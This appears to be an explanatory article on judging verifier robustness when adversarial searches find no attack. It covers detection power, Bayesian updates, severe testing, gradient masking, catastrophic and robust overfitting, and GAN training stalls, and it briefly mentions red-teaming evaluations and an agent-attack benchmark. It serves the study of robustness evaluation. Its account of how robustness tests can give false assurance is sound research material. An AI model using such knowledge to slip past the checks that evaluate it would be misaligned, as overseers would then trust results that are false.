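# When failure to find an attack is evidence that a verifier is robust

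## What does a search that finds no attack tell you?

A verifier is any system that must accept good inputs and reject bad ones, even when someone is trying to fool it. Examples include spam filters, malware scanners, chatbot safety filters, reward models that score a language model's answers during training, and code that checks whether an incoming file is well formed. An attacker is a person, algorithm, or trained model that searches for inputs the verifier gets wrong. People who build verifiers usually run such searches themselves before anyone hostile does. When a search finds no attack, they have to decide how strongly that suggests the verifier is robust.

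Someone sending junk mail rewrites a message until it gets past an office's spam filter. The filter's maintainers retrain it on the messages that got through, and the sender starts rewriting again. Researchers automate this loop in adversarial training, where they train a model, the defender, on attacks generated against it during training. If no junk reaches the office's inboxes for three weeks, the filter may have become good, or the sender may still be trying variations of a trick that stopped working in the first week.

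Nobody can tell which without first stating the threat model, which says what the spammer is allowed to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing image classifiers, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The spammer's goal is to deliver a message that still advertises the product. The spammer might know only whether a test message arrived, or might also know the filter's source code. The spammer can reword the message but can't, for example, bribe the administrator. Without such limits, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the filter. For images, the usual limit is that no pixel may change by more than some small amount. An attack that exceeds the limit may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute the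 claim.

### The loop as an optimisation problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole loop as one objective. For a training set of n examples it comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta_i\in S}\;L(\theta,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

Here xᵢ is the i-th training input, yᵢ is its correct label, and θ stands for the defender's adjustable parameters. The loss L is large when the defender gets the answer wrong. δᵢ is a change to xᵢ, and the set S contains every change the threat model allows.

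In the formula's inner step, the defender stays fixed while the attacker looks for the allowed change that increases its loss the most. In the outer step, the defender's parameters are adjusted to reduce the average loss on those worst cases. The new parameters have new worst cases, so the two steps repeat. If the average worst-case loss ever came close to zero, hardly any allowed change would fool the defender, even among changes nobody had thought of trying.

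All of this depends on the "max", and for a large network nobody computes the true maximum. Instead, an algorithm searches for it and stops somewhere. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the loss while keeping it inside the allowed set. To check whether the search was getting stuck in poor places, they took example images from two standard datasets and restarted it from 100,000 random points around each. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that this kind of search had found about the highest loss it could. As Mądry and colleagues point out, it doesn't rule out an isolated input with a much higher loss that no such search reaches. They describe the aim of defence research as a model with no adversarial examples, "or at least so that an adversary cannot find them easily".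 Either kind of model would produce a run of failed attacks, so failed attacks alone don't show which kind you have.

### One success against many failures

A single valid attack proves a weakness, because the input exists and anyone can run it again. To count as valid, the attack must be checked to confirm that it really succeeded, and this check is called the oracle. In *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, the oracle has to find that protected data reached someone unauthorised; an agent's statement that it has disclosed private data does not establish a leak. Failures need checking too, since an attack that timed out or never reached the agent does not show that the agent resisted it.

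A failed search for an attack proves much less than a successful one, because robustness is what Carlini and colleagues call a negative goal. The defender has to withstand every attack, and the evaluator has tried only some. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) gives two possible explanations for a failed search. Either the classifier is robust, or the attack was too weak to find its errors. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) describes the same asymmetry for attackers who reword financial news to flip a classifier's verdict. A finite list of paraphrases can represent all possible rewordings in the neighbourhood only if it covers that neighbourhood closely enough.

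How much a failed search tells you depends on its detection power, the probability that it would have found a weakness if one existed. Random testing can have very low power. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so a million clean trials are almost no evidence that such failures don't exist. An attacker who deliberately searches for failures can have far more power with far fewer attempts.

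The same asymmetry means that measured robust accuracy, the field's standard score, can be too high but not too low. Robust accuracy is the fraction of test images that the classifier labels correctly and would still label correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that are still labeled correctly. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack breaks 300 of them. Measured robust accuracy is 60%. If another 150 images have a fooling change that the attack missed, the true figure is 45%. Further attacks can only lower the measured figure, and no attack can break an image that has no fooling change. This is why Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the measured figure an upper bound on the true one.

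The gap between measured and true robustness can be very large. One standard network in the work of Salvatore and colleagues scores 94.78% on ordinary images and 0% under attack. An evaluator whose attack did nothing would have reported 94.78% robust accuracy. An upper bound on robustness is also a lower bound on what attackers can do, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), a plan for testing reputation scores against evolved cheating strategies, treats the best attack found as such a lower bound.

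### How much a failed search should move the odds

Let R be the claim that no attack exists within the threat model, and let d be the search's detection power. If R is true, the search finds nothing with probability 1, assuming the oracle never reports a false success. If R is false, the search finds nothing with probability 1 − d. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

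$$\frac{P(R\mid\text{nothing found})}{P(\text{not }R\mid\text{nothing found})}=\frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)}\times\frac{1}{1-d}$$

We start from a 10% chance that the verifier is robust, or odds of 1 to 9. A low starting figure is reasonable for a new defence because later attacks have broken most published ones, and Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the default assumption should be that a new defence is not robust.

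| Detection power | Odds multiply by | New odds | Probability of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 50% | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 90% | 10 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| 99% | 100 | 100 to 9 | 92% |

Counting verifiers makes the surprising 90% row easier to believe. Of 1,000 verifiers, 100 are robust and 900 are fragile. The search exposes 810 of the fragile ones and misses 90. It therefore finds no attack on 190 verifiers, of which 100 are robust. The million random trials above multiply the odds of robustness by about 1.001, which raises the probability from 10% to 10.01%.

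The d in the formula has to be the search's actual power, which people overrate. An example is the search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Early on, searchers listened underwater for the sonar beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. According to *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), that search seems to have passed over the crash site. Investigators later recovered a recorder with its beacon attached, connected the beacon to a fully charged battery, and got no signal. The crash had apparently damaged the beacon. Stone and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, had allowed for some chance of beacon failure in their main probability map. A second map, which assumed that the beacons were dead, gave high probability to the area where the wreck lay. They later thought they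 should have treated beacon failure and wreck location as one joint uncertainty.

The same correction applies to a verifier. Suppose an attack has 90% power when it works, but there is an even chance that something has silently disabled it. Its power is then 45%, and a clean result raises the probability that the verifier is robust from 10% to 17%, instead of the 53% it would reach if the attack were certain to be working. Evaluators can measure power instead of guessing it, for instance by planting a weakness and checking whether the search finds it.

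Repeating the search does not necessarily help. Suppose a fragile verifier has a 90% chance of having a familiar kind of weakness, and an attacker always finds the familiar kinds but never finds any others. The attacker's power is 90%, so a first clean run multiplies the odds that the verifier is robust by ten, which raises the probability from 10% to 53%. If the verifier is still fragile, its weakness is one the attacker cannot find, so a second run will also be clean. Because the second run would be clean whether or not the verifier is robust, its multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 53%. Multiplying the odds by ten again would wrongly give 92%. The second update should use the chance that, if the verifier is fragile, the second search finds a weakness the first one missed.

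Carlini and colleagues make the practical version of this point when they warn against running many nearly identical attacks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave. In Kaur's view, a hundred probes from one expert count as one trial if each is based on the reply to the last. An independent repeat has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Even this standard may be too loose, because a method that can't find a certain kind of attack will miss it whatever the seed.

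### Absence of evidence, and severe tests

If finding an attack would favour fragility, then not finding one must favour robustness at least a little. This follows from the Law of Likelihood. Under this principle, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. The philosopher Elliott Sober used the principle to examine the popular slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence", which is false if taken literally.

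But the two effects can differ hugely in size. Sober's main example is fossils. Finding a fossil intermediate between two species is evidence that they share an ancestor, while not finding one may count for very little, because the fossil record is so patchy. He also discusses a fishing net that cannot hold small fish and so brings up only large ones, whatever lives in the lake. An attacker with a blind spot is like that net. For weaknesses inside the blind spot, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the slogan is right about them.

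The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo starts from the test rather than the hypotheses. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, gives a minimal requirement: a conjecture has not passed a severe test if nobody did much that could have refuted it. Mayo (2026), in a journal article with the same main title, splits this requirement into two conditions. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. For a claim of robustness, the first condition is met when the search finds no attack, and the second when the search has high detection power. Mayo accepts that when a test has high power to detect an effect that matters, a negative result is evidence that the effect is absent. So far, an evaluator would draw the same advice from Sober, Mayo and the odds formula.

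They disagree about what the result measures. With 90% power, a Bayesian who gave the claim a 10% probability before the search gives it 53% afterward, and one who started at 1% ends at about 9%. Mayo assigns the claim no probability. On her account it has passed a fairly severe test, which describes how well people have probed it and doesn't depend on what anyone believed beforehand.

The disagreement is sharper when someone selects which result to publish. Suppose a developer builds twenty defences, all fragile, attacks each with 90% power, and publishes one that survives. The chance of at least one survivor is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. On Mayo's account, this ruins the published result as evidence, because the procedure would very probably have produced a survivor even though no defence was robust. The likelihood ratio for the survivor is still 10, because its own chance of surviving while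 fragile was still one in ten. A Bayesian can reply that the calculation remains sound as long as the prior is: if one in ten such defences is robust, about half of all survivors will be, however many anyone builds. To Mayo, this reply misplaces the problem, because selection weakens the test's ability to expose errors rather than changing how believable the hypothesis is. Stopping rules cause the same disagreement. If a team patches and re-attacks a defence until an attack first fails, the result determines when the team stops, and a likelihood ratio computed on that final run does not reflect this.

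Mayo's other complaint is about comparing a hypothesis with too narrow a rival. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it gives "90% of swans are white" unlimited support relative to that rival, even though it hardly tests the 90% claim. Similarly, an evaluator can compare "robust" with "vulnerable to rewording" and obtain a ratio of 100 without testing for any other vulnerability. The odds formula avoids this problem because "not R" covers every possible weakness. But d must then average over weaknesses nobody has imagined, so part of it is a guess.

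The Bayesian calculation is the right one for a decision about a single verifier, if a fair base rate is available. Mayo's question seems safer for reading someone else's report, because the reader seldom knows how many defences were discarded.

### What "robust" may be claiming

In the formula above, "robust" meant that no attack exists within the threat model. That is the strongest claim, and a single counterexample disproves it. Certified defences establish a version of it by proving that the answer for one specific input stays the same under every allowed change.

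Most published figures are claims only that attacks are rare, or that they work on a limited share of inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that one adversarial example therefore cannot refute a reported robust accuracy of 60%, because that figure already allows for failures. A search that finds no attack must also be weighed differently, since even an acceptable verifier will sometimes be broken. Kaur gives a general formula for this. If a campaign succeeds with probability q₁ against a bad verifier and q₀ against an acceptable one, finding no attack multiplies the odds that the verifier is acceptable by (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, the multiplier is 9. With q₀ at 85%, it is 1.5, which raises a 10% prior to only 14%. Failure is therefore weak evidence when the attacker breaks nearly every verifier, good or bad. A claim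 that failures are rare also depends on how inputs are chosen, because an attacker may be able to calculate the location of a failure that random inputs hit once in a billion.

"Robust" may also mean that attacks exist but take more time or money than an attacker will spend, as with locks and safes. The *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a computer assurance meeting, describes an attempt to measure this, in which students tried to breach a computer system. The time to a breach appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an expected value of four hours. By contrast, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. The two views are compatible, because a ten-second delay deters nobody. A claim of robustness in this sense needs to state how much time or money an attack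 takes and how much an attacker would spend. Even then, a long or expensive search that fails is evidence only about the methods it used. A better method can suddenly make attacks much easier, and copying a known attack may take almost no effort.

### Why a search may come back empty

- No attack exists within the threat model.
- Attacks exist, but they are too rare for a search of this size to hit one.
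- Attacks exist, but finding one costs more than the search had to spend.
- The defence gives gradient-based attacks useless directions while errors remain within reach (gradient masking).
- The attacker has narrowed onto a few kinds of attempt (mode collapse).
- The attacker's methods suit older defences, and nobody adapted them to this one.
- The defender trained against this same attacker and learned its habits.
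- The attack code has a bug or poor settings.
- The attempts timed out or never reached the verifier.
- The oracle missed attacks that succeeded.

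## How can an attack fail against an image classifier that is still fragile?

Most attacks on image classifiers rely on the gradient, which gives the change in the defender's loss for a tiny change in each pixel. If brightening a pixel would raise the loss, the attacker brightens it. Gradients are quick to compute, because training a network already requires the same kind of calculation. But a gradient only describes how the loss behaves very close to one image, so attackers who rely on it for larger changes can miss errors well within the range of changes they could make.

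### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced, uses the gradient once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

ε is the largest change the threat model allows to any pixel, and ∇ₓL lists the slope of the loss for each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel moves up or down by the full ε. If the slopes stayed the same across the allowed range, no attack could do better.

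Projected gradient descent (PGD), the search that Mądry and colleagues used, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The projection Π brings any pixel that has passed its limit back to the limit. PGD-10 means PGD with ten steps.

Imagine an image with only two pixels. Let a and b be the changes to them, each between −1 and 1. Suppose these changes raise the loss by 2a + b − 3ab, and the classifier makes an error once the rise reaches 2.5. At the original image both slopes are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels fully and lands on (1, 1). The rise there is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, and the classifier still gets the image right. PGD with steps of 0.25 sets off in the same direction but ends up elsewhere:

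| Step | Changes (a, b) | Slopes there | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 2, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 1.25, 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.25, −1.25 | 1.19 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 2, −2 | 2 |
| 5 | (1, −0.25) | 2.75, −2 | 2.5 (error) |
| 8 | (1, −1) | 5, −2 | 4 (maximum) |

After the second step the slope for b is negative, so PGD starts lowering b. An evaluator who stopped after four steps would have reported no error. Taking more steps doesn't always help. Starting from (−0.5, 0.75), PGD climbs to (−1, 1), where the rise is only 2 and every small allowed move lowers the loss. Evaluators therefore usually restart PGD from several random points.

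### Leaked labels and masked gradients

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that a network trained on FGSM images classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 86% to 89% of images that FGSM had altered. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes, and using a single step makes those changes so regular that the network can learn to infer the label from them. The paper calls this label leaking and recommends testing with one-step attacks that don't use the correct label. When such an attack replaced FGSM, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72% to 73% under attack.

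If a classifier is more accurate under attack than on clean images, the attack is failing. The threat model allows the attacker to leave an image unchanged, so a perfect attacker could never make the classifier more accurate.

Gradient masking can also make an attack fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three forms of it and reports that seven of nine recent defences relied on it.

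- **Shattered gradients** come from operations that have no useful slope. If a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels, a tiny nudge usually changes nothing. The computed slope is zero and PGD stays where it started, although a larger nudge might fool the classifier.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the network or in how the defence processes the image. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, and the defender then classifies the image with another.
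- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** often occur when a defence passes an image through a network many times in a row. The overall slope is a product of the slopes at each pass. If each of 50 passes multiplies it by 0.1, the result is 10⁻⁵⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

One check for gradient masking is to compare white-box attackers, who can use the defender's gradients, with black-box attackers, who can't. White-box attackers have more information and should do at least as well, so *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats black-box success combined with white-box failure as a strong indication of masking. Researchers came to treat a list of five such signs as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list misses some cases, so passing it doesn't show that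 a defence is free of masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, finds no single procedure that covers deterministic defences, randomised ones, systems that handle several kinds of input, and AI agents.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can produce masking even when nobody designed it into the defence. The risk is greatest when developers try to save money. Training against a ten-step PGD attack takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training, so it is tempting to use single-step FGSM instead.

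Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 18-layer networks and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. They then tested them with 50-step PGD, restarted ten times.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
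| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

In a failure called catastrophic overfitting, a network becomes fairly robust at first. Then its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images, though it still resists FGSM.

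In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a classifier trained against FGSM as its robustness collapsed. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone testing only with FGSM would have seen a sudden improvement. Until then, FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD, since the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

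They attribute this to the loss no longer being close to linear. They measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. During the collapse, this cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Training had rewarded a low loss only at the point FGSM reached, and the network learned a loss surface that curves between the image and that point. The two-pixel classifier's loss surface has this shape, with no rise at (1, 1) and a large one at (1, −1).

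This collapse doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified tiny amounts of noise, and setting that filter to zero brought the cosine back up from 0.08 to 0.71.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (*SORA*, 2026) mapped the bent surface by attacking a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. The network's accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. An attacker with a budget of 6/255 could have made the smaller change, so the high accuracy at 6/255 also shows the attack failing.

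Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it gave the network more varied attacks to learn from. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD to changes that moved every pixel by the full allowed amount, as FGSM does. Training on these less varied attacks gave 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They also found that FGSM with a shorter step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well as FGSM with one. They think a random start helps by making the average change smaller, which keeps it within the range where the loss is nearly linear. It stops helping when the budget grows, and accuracy under PGD was again zero at 10/255.

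Teymourian and colleagues nevertheless made variety central to their method, which varies the step length and adapts it to the curvature of the loss. In their experiments it prevented collapse on a range of datasets and networks without retuning. The two results may both hold, because PGD recomputes its direction as it goes and can find a corner where the classifier fails without any added variety, whereas a single step of fixed length always lands in a predictable place.

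Other recent explanations concern what the network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a particular pattern in the input triggers a particular answer. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network loses features shared by several classes when it collapses. This evidence is a correlation, so the lost features could be either a cause or a symptom of the collapse.

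The collapse is also much faster than it appears in epoch-by-epoch records. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network every 25 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% around the same time. Pan then interpolated linearly from a healthy average of the network's weights to the collapsed weights. Along this path, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77%. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the network to return to the healthy weights.

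In Pan's runs, there was a short warning before the drop, as the directions of the training attack and PGD began to diverge 200 to 300 batches earlier. Teymourian and colleagues get a similar signal with almost no extra computation by comparing the gradient used to build an attack with the gradient at the attacked image, which training computes anyway. In the run they show, the signal began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly separated.

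One remedy for the collapse, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, is to add a penalty when nearby gradients differ. This prevented collapse even at a budget of 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training. Pan instead keeps a running average of the weights over roughly the last 2,000 batches. The collapse is so brief that this average hardly changes, so training restarts from it if PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this guard, and none of four did with it. Pan notes that four clean runs are still compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The guard also can't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually collapses too.

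Single-step training is now competitive with multi-step training on standard tests. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods under the same conditions, using AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, for the final test. The best multi-step method scored 50.49% on CIFAR-10 after about 7,000 seconds of training, and a single-step method called LIET scored 49.99% after about 2,600. But some methods remain unreliable. One averaged 32% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, so one good run is weak evidence that a method avoids collapse.

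### Robust overfitting

A network trained against a stronger attack can still become less robust on new images as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD and measured their error rate on test images attacked with PGD-10. The error rate reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, error under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

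In robust overfitting, the training attack increasingly fails on the training images because the network has fitted those particular images and the attack's changes to them. The same attack succeeds more and more often on new images. An evaluator therefore needs new images to expose robust overfitting, but can keep using the training attack. Catastrophic overfitting requires a different attack, which can be run on the training images. Preventing one doesn't prevent the other. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that their penalty stopped catastrophic overfitting, but longer training still slightly reduced robustness on test images.

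The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them during training, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. Its test error under PGD was 46.9%, almost equal to the 46.7% of the best version from the whole run. Weight penalties and image augmentation did no better on their own. Early stopping also gave plain PGD training much of the improvement that had been credited to newer methods. Stopped at its best point, plain PGD training had an error of 43.2%, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES, which had looked like a substantial advance.

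Robust overfitting is still a problem in recent work. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) finds that Muon, a newer algorithm for updating weights, speeds up the early gains but doesn't prevent the late decline. However, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the decline disappeared for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 when attacker and defender optimised separate objectives.

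Another approach is to train on far more images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) tests this on CIFAR-10 with up to 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the original training set. It notes that some methods meant to reduce robust overfitting lower clean accuracy when combined with synthetic data.

### When to stop training

Training for a fixed number of epochs is the easiest stopping rule, and nobody can change it after seeing the results, but it ignores everything that happens during training. In the CIFAR-10 run by Rice and colleagues, it would have lowered accuracy under attack by about eight points. Monitoring clean accuracy does not solve this problem. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) suggests, based on numerical experiments on regression, that robustness may require stopping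 considerably earlier than the point of lowest ordinary error.

Another approach is to check whether each attack has finished its work. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an attack that started from the image x⁰ and has reached xᵗ, it is:

$$c(x^t)=\max_{x'}\,\langle x'-x^t,\;g\rangle=\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-\langle x^t-x^0,\;g\rangle$$

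Here g is the gradient at xᵗ, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its slopes, the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and x′ ranges over every allowed image. The measure is a straight-line estimate of how much further the loss could rise. At FGSM's endpoint in the two-pixel example, (1, 1), the slopes are −1 and −2, so the measure is 3 − (−3) = 6 and the attack is far from finished. At PGD's endpoint, (1, −1), it is 7 − 7 = 0.

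Wang and colleagues found that attacks with lower values of the measure fooled the network more often. They used it to decide when to stop each attack, accepting weak attacks early in training and requiring nearly finished ones later. Strong attacks early in training may reduce the final robustness, since replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs improved it.

FOSC can be zero even when the attack hasn't found the worst change. In the two-pixel example, it is also zero at (−1, 1), where PGD gets stuck without finding an error. Gradient masking is a worse problem for this measure, because an attack that never moved gets a perfect score if the gradient is zero. FOSC also can't detect robust overfitting if evaluators compute it only on training images, since an attack can converge fully on an image that the network has memorised.

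Stopping training based on held-out accuracy under PGD is common, and both *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) and Pan and Yao use a version of it. This detects robust overfitting and most catastrophic overfitting if the attack is long enough. Wong and colleagues used a check that takes less compute, five-step PGD on one batch of training images, which can catch a sudden collapse but not robust overfitting. Very short attacks can miss even a sudden collapse. While the accuracy of Pan's network under PGD-10 was collapsing, its accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%. Those three steps of 2/255 add up to less than the 8/255 that the threat model allowed.

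Even PGD-10 can overestimate robustness. In Pan and Yao's comparison, one method kept 52.40% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 38.33% under AutoAttack. Pan also describes two collapsed networks that PGD-10 on held-out images failed to detect. The first scored 43.2% on those images and 7.5% under AutoAttack, though the angle between attack gradients revealed the collapse. The second scored 59.2% on the held-out images, and its gradients also looked normal.

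Pan says the second network had memorised the held-out images, which is hard to reconcile with a procedure that kept those images out of training. The attacks may explain part of the discrepancy, because the test that exposed the network used 50 steps instead of ten, as well as new images. The network's accuracy was 25.6% in that test and 7.6% under AutoAttack.

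## What does it mean when one side of a GAN stops improving?

In adversarial training, developers keep the defender and throw the attacks away. A generative adversarial network (GAN) runs a similar contest, but its developers usually want to keep the attacker. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images or other data. A second network, the discriminator, plays the verifier: it receives an image and outputs the probability that the image is real rather than generated. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They trained both on a single quantity:

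$$\min_G\max_D\;V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here x is a real image, z is a list of random numbers, G(z) is the image the generator makes from them, and 𝔼 stands for an average. Training the discriminator raises V by pushing its output towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones. Training the generator lowers V by changing the generated images so that the discriminator's output on them moves towards 1. Training alternates between the two networks.

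For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p/(p + q), where p is how common an image is in the real data and q is how common it is among generated images. If an image is three times as common in the real data as among generated images, the best output is 0.75. Once the generator matches the data exactly, the best output is 0.5 for every image, and the discriminator is right half the time. V is then −log 4, or about −1.39. If real and generated images don't overlap, V is 0 for the best discriminator.

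In theory, then, training should end with a perfect generator and a discriminator that can only guess. But the proof assumes that both networks have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, and that the generator's distribution can be adjusted directly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the convergence results don't apply to real GANs, because training adjusts network parameters instead. In practice, a GAN can stall with either the generator or the discriminator ahead.

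### When the generator never fools the discriminator

When a discriminator rejects every generated image for thousands of updates, the generator may have almost no gradient to learn from, as Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) show in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. The rejections alone therefore don't show that the discriminator is a strong verifier.

The more confidently the discriminator rejects an image, the less the generator learns from the rejection. A discriminator typically computes a score s and converts it to a probability that the image is real, D = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The generator's loss, log(1 − D), then changes with the score at a rate of −D. When D is 0.0001, a small improvement in the score therefore changes the loss by only 1/5,000 as much as it would when D is 0.5.

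Arjovsky and Bottou also explain why discriminators become so confident. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into an image of 12,288 pixel values can only produce images on thin sheets, of at most 100 dimensions, within the space of all possible images. Real photographs probably lie on thin sheets too. Two such sheets hardly ever coincide over a sizeable region, much as two curves scribbled on paper cross at points instead of running along together. Some discriminator can therefore separate real from generated images perfectly, with an output that is flat around nearly all of them, even if the sheets are very close together and the fakes look excellent.

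To check this, they trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 updates, even against the 25-epoch generator, whose images looked remarkably good. Over 4,000 discriminator updates, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude.

A discriminator can evidently defeat both good and bad generators completely, so winning is weak evidence of its strength. The theorem also determines the discriminator's output only on and near the images it is separating, so it might accept anything a different generator could produce elsewhere. The problem resembles gradient masking. As the gradient vanishes, the generator loses its ability to find the discriminator's weaknesses, so further failures barely change the odds that the discriminator is robust.

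Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed the weak gradients early in training, and suggested that the generator maximise log D instead. The rate is then 1 − D, which stays large when the discriminator is confident that an image is fake. But Arjovsky and Bottou found that with this loss, the generator's gradients became large and noisy as they trained the discriminator closer to its optimum, and updating the generator with them made the images worse. They also calculated that when the discriminator is optimal, this loss penalises unrealistic images heavily but hardly penalises the generator for missing some kinds of image, which may be why GANs tend to produce sharp pictures with too little variety.

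### When the discriminator finds no difference

In the opposite kind of stall, the discriminator's accuracy sits at 50%. A broken discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every image would also score 50%, so an evaluator should rule that out first. But *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves that even the best discriminator of limited size can miss a severe lack of variety in the generator's images.

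Suppose a generator only ever produces images from a fixed stock of real ones, drawn at random. According to their result, if the stock holds roughly (p log p)/ε² images, leaving out constants and some smaller factors, a discriminator with p parameters can't tell it from the full distribution by more than a small margin ε. Opinion polls rely on similar reasoning. A few thousand randomly chosen people will closely match the whole country on every question in a short questionnaire. A discriminator compares average scores, and p parameters allow few enough different scoring rules that one random stock can match the full distribution on all of them at once.

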